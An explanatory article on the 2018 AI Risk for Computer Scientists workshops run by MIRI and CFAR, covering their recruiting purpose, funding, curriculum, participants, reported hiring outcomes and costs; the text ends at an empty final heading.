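# The 2018 AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops

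## Why did MIRI and CFAR start the workshops in 2018?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops to get technically able people to think harder about AI risk. MIRI also hoped to hire some of them. Both organisations were nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. MIRI did research on the dangers of advanced AI, and CFAR taught reasoning techniques. The workshops were free residential events of four or five days at which programmers and computer scientists studied and argued about those dangers. The first took place in February 2018, seven more followed that year, and the series continued until early 2020.

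AI risk here means the possibility that AI systems more capable than people cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The technical problem behind it is AI alignment, which CFAR and MIRI defined in *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2018) as building AI systems that reliably do what their users want, even when the systems are much more capable than the users across a broad range of tasks. MIRI's staff worried most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can.

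MIRI approached the problem mathematically. Since 2014 its main research programme, Agent Foundations, had dealt with questions such as how a reasoner should make decisions when it is itself part of the world it is reasoning about. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Engineers would not learn how to build a safe AI from the answers to such questions.

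CFAR's history is closely tied to MIRI's. Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces CFAR's origins to 2011. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, kept finding that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, volunteered to work on the problem. In December 2016, Salamon wrote publicly about CFAR's new focus on AI safety. By 2018, she was both CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board.

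### From mathematicians to programmers

For years MIRI had little use for most programmers. Soares wrote that only a rather unusual kind of mathematician could speed up its research, and that a recruit had to share the existing researchers' taste in problems very closely.

That began to change in 2017. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI reported that its senior staff now expected AGI somewhat sooner than they had a year or two before. One reason was that DeepMind's AlphaGo had overtaken the best human Go players without, in MIRI's view, any new conceptual breakthrough. The change was moderate, and staff still saw a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. MIRI also started exploratory research in new directions, for which it wanted software engineers who could build and test ideas quickly. That summer it ran a trial in which participants trained as research engineers.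 It hired one of them, according to its *2017 in review* (2018).

By December, MIRI (2017) was telling donors to its year-end fundraiser that it planned to hire around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers, which would roughly double the research team. Its previous goal had been to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and then stay at that size. It now expected to reach that size much faster and keep growing, and it did not expect to run out of important work for skilled recruits.

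The new research made this kind of growth possible because it involved writing software. Soares gave only an outline of the work. One theme was a search for new foundations for optimisation, designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the resulting systems. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network in many small steps to reduce its errors. A second theme was to find parts of cognition that could be made transparent, and a third was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into a computational environment. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

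An engineer working on such a project gets clear feedback because the code either passes the compiler's checks or doesn't. Soares also thought that the new work "gives out its own guideposts" more than Agent Foundations did, and that MIRI could therefore relax, but not drop, its demand for a close match in research taste.

MIRI's hiring criteria loosened over the same months. In December 2017 it wanted "exceptional software engineers", preferably with machine learning experience. Its two main requirements were programming ability and "value alignment", roughly a commitment to the organisation's aims. In November 2018 Soares asked for generally capable people who "natively think in math or code" and took seriously the problem of becoming less confused about alignment. The benchmark was a high-end programmer at Google. Applicants didn't need a PhD, a machine learning background or research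 experience. Dropping the preference for machine learning fits MIRI's research, which sought an alternative to mainstream methods rather than improvements to them. MIRI now accepted a wider range of backgrounds, but the standard of ability stayed high, and few programmers who met it would have had any reason to be following MIRI's work.

### Recruiting for research that MIRI did not publish

MIRI had meanwhile become harder to follow, because from early 2017 it published less and less of its research. In the November 2018 post, Soares called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default" and explained that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

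One reason Soares gave was that an insight into alignment might also help other people build more powerful AI, and nobody could easily tell in advance which insights would. Researchers who knew this tended to avoid whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. Soares also said that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time that MIRI, which considered its work urgent, preferred to spend on research.

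The first drawback Soares listed was that MIRI would have a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers, since publishing less meant fewer chances to try working with outsiders. He expected MIRI to accept most of the other drawbacks, but promised it would work hard to offset some of this one and referred readers to the post's section on joining the team. That section lists the AIRCS workshop among the ways to approach MIRI. This is the most direct link in MIRI's own writing between the secrecy and the workshops. The post came nine months after the first workshop, so it may not reflect what the organisers were thinking in February, but by then MIRI had been retreating from publishing for a year and the recruitment problem already existed.

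In the same post, Soares stressed that MIRI was not trying to persuade the wider field of machine learning to take safety seriously, since many others were already doing that kind of outreach. On this view, MIRI would have had little reason to pay for workshops mainly to spread concern about AI risk, but it would have had reason to pay for them to find researchers.

### An earlier experiment

CFAR had already tried a workshop for AI specialists, "CFAR for Machine Learning Researchers", which it advertised for 30 August to 4 September 2016, with four days of its usual rationality training and one more day for discussing the long-term effects of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid $111,757 for the workshop, according to Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*. Kumar also reproduces the project summary, which contains the basic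 argument for teaching the two subjects together. The argument is that even very intelligent people have biases that are especially likely to distort their judgement about alignment, and that the leaders of the young field had found it crucial to know about these biases and practise overcoming them.

"CFAR for ML", as its organisers called it for short, resembled the AIRCS workshops but was a one-off event outside that series, and MIRI did not co-run it. It was intended for students and researchers already in AI, whereas AIRCS sought programmers of any background. Only its last day covered AI, which later took up about half the AIRCS curriculum. The event gave CFAR some practice in teaching rationality and AI to a technical audience.

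### Eight workshops between February and November

MIRI and CFAR held the first AIRCS workshop in February 2018. For much of the year, MIRI described the series in public without naming it. In September, in *Summer MIRI Updates*, MIRI (2018) described "invite-only workshops" with CFAR for potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds, and asked anyone interested to email Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris, a software engineer who had recently joined the research staff, also helped with recruiting. MIRI had found the workshops very useful for getting to know candidates and had since hired one of them. At the end of September, MIRI (2018) still called them only "a new engineer-oriented workshop series".

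In November 2018, Soares invited readers to apply for a "4.5-day AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop" or to nominate a friend, though Shlegeris would admit only people who seemed likely to clear MIRI's technical bar for hiring. A few days later, MIRI (2018) reported in its fundraiser post that it had run one workshop in February and seven since then, with more to come in 2019. MIRI gave the same total of eight when it reviewed 2018 the following year, so all eight seem to have taken place before the end of November, about one every six weeks. That pace was demanding for events that occupied staff day and night, which suggests that the organisers decided early on that the format worked.

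MIRI and CFAR mentioned recruitment every time they described the workshops' purpose, but gave it somewhat different weight. The September post is about hiring. In November, Soares described the scope as wider than hiring for MIRI, with the aim of bringing very capable computer scientists together "to try to fathom AI risk". In its review of 2018, MIRI put good discussion first, then helping participants work out whether and how to contribute, and only then finding out who might want to join MIRI or another alignment group. CFAR, which was not doing the hiring, gave the bluntest account. In its December 2019 progress report, it said that the workshops existed to recruit and train programmers for technical alignment research, and were designed primarily to benefit MIRI's research programmes (CFAR, 2019).

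CFAR gave up other work to run the series. It kept its total number of workshop days roughly constant from 2017 to 2019, and from 2018 it spent about a third of its staff time on AIRCS. This was a large commitment to another organisation's hiring needs, but it followed from the shift towards AI safety that Salamon had described at the end of 2016.

### The money

The workshops were free and covered everyone's travel, so they needed a sponsor, and MIRI had just become much richer. It raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42% of this came in cryptocurrency, whose price had risen sharply. The largest cryptocurrency gifts were $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and about $765,000 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. The December fundraiser brought in around $2.5 million, twice its highest target.

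MIRI had told donors in advance that it would use a very large surplus to speed up recruitment, for instance with well-paid trial periods and more outreach in communities where it expected to find strong candidates. The workshops closely match the outreach plan. In its November 2018 fundraiser post, MIRI listed "AI Risk for Computer Scientists" first among the ways unexpected support had changed its decisions, explaining that it had spent more on the workshops than it otherwise would have. It did not claim that the workshops existed because of this support. The hiring plan came before most of the December money, and the first workshop took place within about two months of the fundraiser, so it seems more likely that MIRI would have tried something similar anyway and that the donations let it run eight workshops.

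### The other ways into MIRI

AIRCS was one of several recruiting programmes that MIRI ran in 2018, and the only one built around engineers. The AI Summer Fellows Program, also run jointly with CFAR, lasted 18 days in June and July and took people much further into research. It drew more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places in 2017, and was more mathematical than the year before. Six research interns attended it as part of a ten-week summer internship, and MIRI took on three more interns later in the year. Soares recommended both the programme and the internship to mathematicians interested in Agent Foundations and steered computer scientists elsewhere. The division was still in place in 2019, when CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* described an annual two-week programme that focused more on mathematics and five-day AIRCS workshops, held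 about every two months, that leaned towards computer science.

The remaining scheme, the AI Safety Retraining Program, was for people considering a change of career. It paid programmers and other technical people a stipend so they could leave their jobs and study full-time for three to six months. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave MIRI $150,000 for the program. Shlegeris, who also decided whom to admit to the workshops, picked the candidates without a formal application process, and two people received grants in 2018.

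## What happened at a workshop, and who was there?

At an AIRCS workshop, roughly 15 to 20 technical people and a team of instructors stayed in the same house for about four days. According to MIRI's application page, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the morning and afternoon were filled with talks, classes, discussions and walks, and the evenings were for games, a night hike or more conversation. The organisers paid for food, lodging and flights from anywhere in the world, and took the group on the two-hour drive from Berkeley to Bodega Bay, a small town on the Pacific coast.

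The page in its present form dates from 2023. Timelines Wiki, a site that collects chronologies, quotes the same description of the curriculum from a copy dated September 2019, a year and a half after the first workshop. MIRI's announcements in 2018 gave few details of the programme. However, CFAR's *January Newsletter* (2019), which covered the previous months, described an "intensive 4-day introduction" to AI risk, the basics of CFAR's rationality training and the possibility of doing technical research on alignment. The basic format and the combination of subjects therefore go back to 2018.

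Arthur Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop*, a participant's account of a later event, is the main source for the timetable, exercises and individual talks. Milchior, a logician and former postdoctoral researcher, applied to MIRI after reading a message from Shlegeris in February 2019, and attended as a candidate for an internship that he did not get. He wrote largely from memory and later accepted that he had misunderstood some of what he heard. By the time he attended, the organisers had repeatedly revised the programme and given AI risk a larger share of it, so the sessions he describes may not all have existed in 2018.

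### Where the workshops met

CFAR did not yet own the Bodega Bay house when the series began. In 2017 it rented space for each of its events, which cost almost $500,000. In its venue update, CFAR (2017) announced that it had agreed terms for the Bay Hill Mansion, a former bed and breakfast, but still needed the money to buy it. CFAR had a mortgage by early March, according to *EA Newsletter March 6, 2018* (Effective Altruism Newsletter, 2018).

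In its *May Newsletter* of 2018, CFAR reported that it had completed the purchase of the house and planned to hold its first workshop there that summer. It had already run two "Rationality and AI Risk for Programmers" workshops, which were almost certainly the first AIRCS workshops under an earlier name. These must have taken place elsewhere, though CFAR did not say where, so the house can have hosted at most six of the year's eight workshops. By 10 August the house was "up and running" after months of renovation, according to CFAR's archived list of updates, *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*. In January 2019 CFAR wrote that it now used the house regularly for its Bay Area programmes.

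The building suited small-group teaching. CFAR's current rental page, *Venue*, lists a main classroom that movable walls can make smaller, a basement room for about 15 people and an octagonal room for eight to ten, which CFAR recommends for intimate group conversations. The page also lists 12 bedrooms with 50 beds, and most AIRCS participants shared bedrooms.

### The participants and the staff

CFAR (2019) acknowledged in its progress report that the series' name was slightly misleading. Most participants were programmers, but the organisers also accepted mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills. Nobody needed to know anything about AI risk or rationality training beforehand.

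MIRI looked for participants in communities whose ways of thinking it considered well suited to the subject, and gave functional programming as an example. Functional programmers build software largely from functions in the mathematical sense, which always return the same output for the same input and change nothing else. This makes it easier to reason about what a program will do. In November 2018, when MIRI announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of libraries for the functional language Haskell, it said that the central difficulty for future engineers would probably be that the building blocks of AI were not transparent enough. It expected functional programmers to be particularly good at developing the new foundations this would require.

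Some participants came from outside that community. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who attended in 2018 and later joined MIRI, had studied computer engineering and spent two years at the self-driving car company Cruise Automation. MIRI said he worked on planning and prediction there. Milchior found that most participants at the later workshop were computer scientists, and most of the rest were mathematicians. He also knew that the organisers had invited an economist who was president of the French branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

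The participants' knowledge of AI risk varied far more than their technical ability. One person was writing a doctoral thesis related to AI safety, and another could recall which researcher had made which argument in which paper. Others had come out of curiosity, or to find out why effective altruists talked about AI so much. The staff pitched the sessions so that everybody could follow, but newcomers could not always keep up when well-read participants drew on what they knew in conversations with the staff.

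Most of the instructors were current or former employees of MIRI and CFAR. Milchior describes sessions led by Anna Salamon and by Shlegeris, who had worked at PayPal and been the first employee of the recruiting company Triplebyte before he joined MIRI. Kmett also attended and talked at length about Haskell and the theory of programming languages. He has been to perhaps eight or ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with the kind of programmers who knew his work. MIRI announced his appointment only at the end of November 2018, so he was on staff almost entirely for the later workshops.

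### Four days in small groups

The organisers gave varying lengths for a workshop, from four days to five, perhaps because they counted the same event differently. Milchior's workshop lasted four days and five nights. Sessions ran for 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks between them and longer breaks for lunch and dinner. During some breaks, everyone spent two minutes tidying whatever was nearest.

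For almost every session, the staff split the participants into two to four groups and taught each group the same material in turn. They kept changing the groups, so by the end everyone had done the same activities and met everyone else. Milchior liked this arrangement because it allowed real discussion with the instructor. It also took a lot of staff time, since instructors had to teach each class two to four times. Even then, they often ran out of time before they could help each participant with an exercise.

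Participants ran two of the sessions, with activities of their choice. One gave a lecture that Milchior remembers as covering category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and quantum circuits. Others wrote Haskell together. Milchior offered an introduction to Anki, a flashcard program, but nobody chose it. On the last night, a party replaced the classes. He was surprised that the small talk was often far more technical than the workshop's sessions.

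### The rationality training

In December 2019 CFAR described the curriculum as about half rationality training and half material on the alignment problem. Instructors explained a technique and then asked participants to try it on a problem related to AI or from their own lives. Milchior chose personal problems because he had no idea how to begin on the AI ones.

One of the techniques was double crux, a method for two people who disagree. They look for a narrower claim that they also disagree about and that both of their conclusions depend on. Whoever turns out to be wrong about this claim should then change their mind about the original question.

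Just after the session on double crux, Milchior and staff discussed whether AGI was coming. His report has enough detail to show how the method would work, though it doesn't describe the discussion step by step. Suppose a staff member thinks AGI will arrive within a few decades and Milchior doubts it. Each of them lists their reasons and asks of each one, "If I stopped believing this, would I change my mind?"

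The staff member believes that the field is fewer than ten breakthroughs away from AGI and that progress is fast, but would have to expect AGI much later if the breakthroughs stopped. Milchior believes that AGI requires fundamental discoveries that nobody is likely to fund. He argued that companies do not fund decades of research that brings in no money and that competitors could use, and that universities are short of funds and push researchers to publish quickly. If he became convinced that institutions would keep making such discoveries, he would lose his main reason for doubt. Both conclusions therefore depend on the prospects for fundamental research, so the two can argue about that instead of AGI, for example by looking at who paid for important discoveries in the past.

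A claim that looks like a crux may not be one. Staff also told Milchior that if progress in AI stalled, researchers would still reach AGI by simulating a human brain. The future of machine learning would not be a crux for somebody who relied on both routes, because a slowdown there would not make them give up an early date for AGI. The wider claim about fundamental research would still be one if Milchior was right that brain simulation also needs new discoveries. He left the conversation thinking that a big difference between him and most of the staff was that he was far more pessimistic about the future of research. He did not change his mind about AGI, but he now knew what the disagreement was about, though he was not sure that the class had helped him to see it.

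Inner simulation, or "inner sim", uses the expectations that people form without deliberate reasoning. A person imagines an outcome in detail and notices how surprising it feels. For example, a programmer who plans to study machine learning for six months might imagine having learned very little by the end. If this doesn't feel surprising, the plan probably has a weakness, and the first explanation that comes to mind is a good place to look for it. The technique works best for situations that resemble ones the person has been in before. A feeling about what year AGI will arrive is much weaker evidence, because nobody in 2018 or 2019 had experienced such an event.

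Milchior lists several other techniques without explaining them. Question substitution is the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, someone who is asked when AGI will arrive might answer based on how much the latest AI system impressed them. "Bucketing" deals with the mistake of treating two questions as one. A programmer might refuse to consider whether AI is dangerous because they think a yes would mean having to leave their job. In focusing, people pay attention to a vague bodily sense of a problem until they find words that fit it.

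### The complaint about circling

Circling is a guided group conversation in which participants describe what they are feeling and noticing at that moment. Someone might say that they are bored, or that the last remark made them tense, and the group keeps discussing that reaction rather than an outside topic. Milchior's workshop had two circles in small groups over the first two days and a long one for everybody on the third.

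The staff told participants that they would not really learn what circling was, because circles could differ as much as seemingly unrelated pieces of music. Milchior found this "extremely strange and dubious". He did not know what the exercise was for or how to judge whether he had done it correctly. As far as he could tell, it was practice in putting feelings into words and thinking about one's own thinking, which he already did when he wrote his blog.

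Another participant was blunter, and asked why they were circling when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. Milchior decided to trust the organisers and wait for the point to become clear. When people asked why so much of the workshop was about other things, one answer he heard was that AI safety needed contact with many other fields, since useful ideas might come from any of them. That is a good reason to invite a logician to talk about logic, but a poor defence of circling, which does not bring in knowledge from other fields. The organisers may have thought that people discussing a possible catastrophe needed practice in noticing their own reactions, but Milchior does not report anyone telling him so.

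He had also heard that CFAR did not usually include circling in its ordinary workshops because it was less effective there. If that is right, the organisers chose it specifically for AIRCS. No published timetable shows whether they were already using it in 2018.

### The sessions on AI

MIRI divided the AI material into forecasting, different people's ideas about where the technical problems lie, and possible paths for research. The organisers also taught views other than MIRI's. CFAR's example was the work on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI.

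IDA starts with a person and a weak AI assistant. In the amplification step, the person breaks a hard question into easier parts, gives each part to a copy of the assistant and combines the answers. Together they can do more than a single assistant could. In the distillation step, engineers train a new assistant to give the same answers directly and much faster. The cycle then repeats with the improved assistant. Christiano hoped that each new assistant would be more capable but still as trustworthy as the person supervising it. The plan could fail if some important questions can't be broken into parts, or if small training errors build up over successive rounds.

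IDA tries to train systems safely with the usual methods of machine learning, whereas MIRI was looking for new foundations. Participants who heard about both would have learned that the specialists disagreed about where the main difficulty was. CFAR mentioned IDA only in December 2019, so it may have entered the curriculum after 2018.

Milchior describes in detail a 70-minute forecasting talk in which Shlegeris compared computers with brains and with evolution. The calculation for a brain multiplies the number of neurons by how many times each fires per second, while the one for computers uses the number of processors, their speed and their memory. Milchior gives no figures, so the following ones are rough illustrations. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, and if each fires ten times a second, that makes a trillion firings a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2019 could do more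 than 100,000 trillion calculations a second, or more than 100,000 for every firing. By this measure, existing supercomputers should already have been able to simulate a person.

Shlegeris then extended the comparison to all living creatures on Earth, which implied that future supercomputers should be able to simulate the whole evolution of life. This matters for forecasting because evolution led to human intelligence without anyone designing it, so a computer that repeated the process might produce intelligence even if no programmer understood how. Yet nobody had come close to running either simulation. Shlegeris asked the participants what they thought and what was wrong with the argument.

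Milchior answered that a simulation would have to include the creatures' surroundings and interactions as well as their brains. He had a more basic objection that he kept to himself, partly because he found it hard to put into words. He thought that technology works only when someone has a plan and makes a precise effort, and that a powerful computer does not supply the program. He had once taught introductory programming, and the talk reminded him of students who asked why their code didn't work when he was still trying to understand why they had expected it to.

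Milchior was right that the comparison cannot show that anyone will build AGI once the hardware exists. It can still give a rough idea of when computing power will stop being the main obstacle. His spoken objection raises the amount of computing needed but doesn't make the method useless for that purpose. Shlegeris may not have believed the argument as it stood, either. He often asked participants for their opinions and their reasons for disagreeing, and Milchior's unspoken answer was the kind of reply he had asked for.

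More broadly, Milchior criticized most of the AI discussions as too general for him to say anything concrete about them. One speaker explained in detail how an attempt to simulate the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, had failed for technical reasons, but this didn't help him understand alignment either. After all the lectures, he still did not know what a person could do to help or why the staff thought the risk was so high. When he asked how to help, a staff member suggested that he read online forums about alignment and write down any ideas he had.

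He accepted that an unaligned AI would be extremely dangerous, and that even a two per cent chance of it destroying all life within a century would justify a hundred research careers. His most frequent question about the size of the risk was why the staff believed the chance was at least that high. The answers he reports are mostly about whether AGI would arrive soon, with little about why it would then be likely to kill everyone, although his question depended on both. He still considered his attempt to understand the staff's reasons "kind of a success", thanks mostly to private conversations.

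### Fear, and the "rule" about raising the subject

Some people panic when they begin to take AI risk seriously, and the staff tried to prepare participants for this. In one exercise, Salamon asked for all the reasons thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. The answers included that it could help someone build AGI sooner and that it might leave people too frightened to do anything. Milchior thought the staff "really cared about us" and wanted to be sure participants could cope with the thoughts the workshop might provoke. He wondered why CFAR didn't offer the same help to people who worried about global warming or poverty, if its techniques were so useful for facing terrible things.

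He also wrote that Salamon had told participants not to talk about AI safety to anyone who had not expressed a wish to hear about it. They could mention the term, or share a book with a warning to read it only when ready, but should not go into detail until they were sure the other person wanted it.

Salamon and Shlegeris objected to this in comments under Milchior's post. Shlegeris called it a substantial misunderstanding, and said that Salamon had been describing her own thoughts about how people should relate to AI risk. Salamon wrote that neither she nor AIRCS had made any official request of that kind. She usually followed such a rule herself, with exceptions, and when people asked her whether they should "spread the word", she often told them she was cautious about it. She wanted to give people enough space to take in a difficult subject at their own pace. Milchior replied that he had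 understood it as a common rule of behaviour rather than a rule of the workshop, and compared it to not showing pictures of slaughterhouses to people who haven't chosen to look. The corrections address whether the organisers told participants to keep quiet, but largely don't change Milchior's description of Salamon's own practice.

The staff's caution also limited what the workshop covered. When Milchior asked a MIRI researcher why there was no lecture on how soon AGI might arrive, the researcher said they did not want to be the one to tell everybody that they were going to die in the next few decades. Milchior partly understood, but thought that explaining this was "kind of the point of being there".

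## What did the workshops produce, and what did they cost?

By May 2019, the eight workshops of 2018 had given MIRI one full-time employee, four interns and about ten people it hoped to hire. The cost is harder to establish because the money went through two organisations' accounts and was mixed with spending on other programmes.

The employee was almost certainly Ben Weinstein-Raun, the former self-driving car engineer. In September 2018, MIRI said that he had taken part in a workshop and that this had "eventually led to him coming on board". MIRI did not name the employee in its later counts, but it counted only one hire. The other two research staff MIRI added in 2018 were Edward Kmett and James Payor.

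MIRI published its counts in its November 2018 fundraiser post and its review of the year. CFAR gave figures for the whole series in its August 2019 newsletter and updated them in its December progress report.

| Date | Reported by | Workshops covered | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | MIRI | 2018 | One full-time research hire; about ten people with good prospects of joining in 2019, including two recent interns |
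| May 2019 | MIRI | 2018 | One full-time hire; four internships at MIRI; about ten people with good prospects of joining within a year; several people at other safety organisations |
| August 2019 | CFAR | All since February 2018 | Eight people in new full-time AI safety jobs, about half of whom said AIRCS had played a substantial role; several internships |
| December 2019 | CFAR | All since February 2018 | Six MIRI hires; twelve people who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, with AIRCS playing a "non-trivial causal role" in nine cases; three of the twelve had since left |

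### Reading the counts together

Adding the rows together would count some people several times. A programmer who attended a workshop in mid-2018, became an intern at MIRI that autumn and joined the staff in early 2019 could appear in every row, and twice in the last one.

The rows also measure different things. MIRI counted people who had attended in 2018, while CFAR counted everyone up to the date of writing. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser post reports eight more workshops that year (MIRI 2019), so CFAR's December figures cover about twice as many events as MIRI's. CFAR's August figure is for full-time jobs anywhere in AI safety. Its December figure adds internships but excludes jobs outside technical research. CFAR had already mentioned several interns in August, so the rise from eight to twelve may include few or no new people.

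CFAR also changed how it decided whether to credit AIRCS for a career move. In August it relied on what the eight people said about their own moves, but in December it judged for itself whether AIRCS had made a non-trivial difference. A workshop can easily meet that standard without having played a substantial role, so the increase from about half to three-quarters is not evidence that the workshops had become more effective.

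MIRI's hires are the only outcome that can be tracked over time. By November 2018, MIRI had hired one participant and thought that about ten people had good prospects of joining during 2019. CFAR reported that MIRI had hired six participants by December 2019. So at most five of the roughly ten prospects had joined by then. The number may be lower, because some of the five new hires may not have attended a workshop until 2019.

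Six hires still made a large difference to an organisation of MIRI's size. By December 2019 its research staff had grown by eight in two years, close to its goal of about ten. The eight included one person on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to start in February. If all six AIRCS graduates were in research jobs and had stayed, they made up most of that growth. MIRI said it typically drew its hires and job trials from the workshops.

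Other graduates went to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the research organisation Ought and OpenAI's alignment team. Of the three who had left by December, two had been interns, whose positions were temporary, and one had left a full-time job.

### A rough conversion rate

Later AIRCS workshops had about 15 to 20 participants. If the eight workshops in 2018 were the same size, they had 120 to 160 places in total. One hire would then equal 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of places, the four internships about 3 per cent, and the ten prospects 6 to 8 per cent.

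The same calculation gives a higher rate for the whole series. Sixteen workshops by the end of 2019 would have had 240 to 320 places. MIRI's six hires are about 2 per cent of those places, and the twelve people in technical safety jobs or internships are 4 to 5 per cent. The rate per person was probably a little higher, because one workshop in the summer of 2019 was for people who had already attended. The 2018 rate is lower partly because MIRI made its first count within weeks of that year's last workshop, and CFAR had found with earlier programmes that people sometimes changed careers a couple of years later.

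MIRI wanted only about ten people and set a high standard for them, so it could reach its goal even at a rate of 1 or 2 per cent. Whether this was a sensible way to recruit depends on how much each place cost and how many of those people MIRI would have hired anyway.

### MIRI's spending

MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, about $950,000 more than the $2.8 million it had projected. In its review of the year, MIRI listed the main reasons:

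- About $300,000 went on securing, renovating and fitting out a new office. MIRI had to start paying for it two months before it could move in.
- About $170,000 went on nine research interns, who stayed for an average of two and a half months. MIRI paid them more than it otherwise could have, partly to attract engineers with other offers.
- The two retraining grants came to $54,000.

MIRI added that most of the remaining extra money for programme activities went to AIRCS. Subtracting the three items from the overrun leaves about $425,000, but the workshops could have cost more or less than that. Some of the $425,000 went on legal fees for staff visas, small overruns elsewhere in the budget and pay rises for staff who had been earning well below market rates. But the overrun includes only spending above the original plan. MIRI already intended to recruit heavily when it drew up that plan,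 so the $2.8 million may have included some money for workshops. The salaries of MIRI employees who taught at the workshops come under personnel.

Four of the 2018 participants took internships, so the internships were also partly a second stage of the same recruiting effort. By May 2019, MIRI wanted to hire three of its nine interns and had made formal offers to two. The cost of recruiting someone this way included a few months of intern pay as well as a workshop place.

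Tax returns narrow the range only slightly. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in its database of American nonprofits' annual tax returns (Form 990), lists MIRI's expenses as $3,660,550 in 2018 and $2,123,167 in 2017. The 2018 total is slightly below MIRI's own figure. MIRI had warned that its formal accounts would differ, partly because they spread the cost of renovations over several years.

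Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a more detailed copy of the same return, lists $273,568 for conferences and meetings. AIRCS was probably a large part of this, along with other events MIRI helped pay for. The return lists only $14,972 for travel, which could not have covered flights for more than a hundred participants. Those flights must be recorded under conferences and meetings, in MIRI's payments to contractors, or in CFAR's accounts.

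For a sense of scale, if the eight workshops accounted for the whole conferences line, each would have cost about $34,000, or between $1,700 and $2,300 per place. That could plausibly cover a flight, several nights' lodging and meals, but it does not include anyone's pay.

### CFAR's money and staff time

In an informal financial overview, CFAR (2019) put its 2018 spending at about $2.6 million. Around 40 per cent went on buying and renovating the Bodega Bay house, a quarter on salaries and the rest on programmes and running costs. The overview's figures for each type of workshop include only the expenses CFAR would have avoided by not holding those workshops, so they leave out salaries and the upkeep of the house.

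CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2018 uses broader categories. It lists $759,967 under "specialized programs", meaning programmes other than CFAR's main workshops or its research and training. AIRCS fits this description, but so do the summer fellows programme and the camps for high-school students that were legally part of CFAR.

CFAR's largest contribution may have been the third of its staff time that went into AIRCS. CFAR seems to have estimated this share from the mix of workshops, reasoning that employees spent most of their remaining hours preparing for workshops. The year's salaries were a quarter of $2.6 million, or $650,000, so a third of them would be a little over $200,000, before benefits and payroll taxes.

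CFAR's spending cannot simply be added to MIRI's, because MIRI reimbursed some of CFAR's costs. In December 2019, CFAR was expecting roughly $215,000 from MIRI for AIRCS and the summer fellows programme. That was the amount outstanding for both programmes on one date, so it does not show the annual cost of AIRCS.

The work was also hard on CFAR's staff, who spent about a third of their working days at workshops. There they worked for nearly all their waking hours and sometimes stayed up late to deal with a sudden problem. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by the end of 2019, five said burnout was a substantial reason. AIRCS and the summer fellows programme together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019. Staff had little time left to learn or get better at their jobs, and CFAR was considering month-long breaks between periods of workshops.

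### Would the recruits have come anyway?

The outcome counts cover what people did after a workshop, whether or not they would have done it anyway. CFAR said in its progress report that it could not confidently estimate how much difference the workshops made, even in the clearest cases, because neither its staff nor the participants could predict well what would have happened if they had never met.

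MIRI credited the workshop with bringing in Weinstein-Raun, for example, and it was in a good position to know. But he was an experienced engineer at a time when MIRI was openly looking for engineers. Without the workshop, he might have applied a few months later, or he might never have considered the job. MIRI would have recorded one hire whether AIRCS brought him in a few months sooner or changed his career.

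The same uncertainty affects the nine cases in which CFAR thought AIRCS had made a difference. If each person had a 50 per cent chance of taking a similar position anyway, the workshops added four or five people to the field. If the chance was 80 per cent, they added fewer than two. These percentages are invented, but both are compatible with a "non-trivial causal role".

CFAR said that details of its estimates would soon follow in a document called *2019 Impact Data*. On 30 December its executive director, Telleen-Lawton (2019), was still telling supporters in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* to expect posts about metrics from a colleague, Dan Keys. The progress report does not explain how CFAR picked out the nine cases. Both organisations were raising money when they published some of these figures, which gave them a reason to present the results favourably.

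If more suitable people applied than the house could hold, the organisers could have estimated the workshops' effect by choosing among them at random and later comparing the careers of those admitted with those turned away. But so few people changed careers that, over a year of workshops, each group would have included only a handful of people who became researchers, too few to detect any but a very large effect.

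CFAR's best-known figure is weaker evidence about AIRCS. CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five organisations and found that 38 had attended one of its workshops. But it thought workshops had helped cause at least 15 of these careers, possibly fewer than half of the 38. The figure also covers all of CFAR's programmes, most of which had nothing to do with AIRCS.

The counts may also leave out real benefits. CFAR guessed that about half of its impact came from effects other than career changes, such as useful friendships and clearer reasoning about threats to humanity's survival. Many participants reported that a workshop had made them comfortable seriously considering alignment work. CFAR did not understand this effect well enough to know what to improve, and it acknowledged that its evidence for such benefits was harder for outsiders to assess.

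### What funders and MIRI thought it was worth

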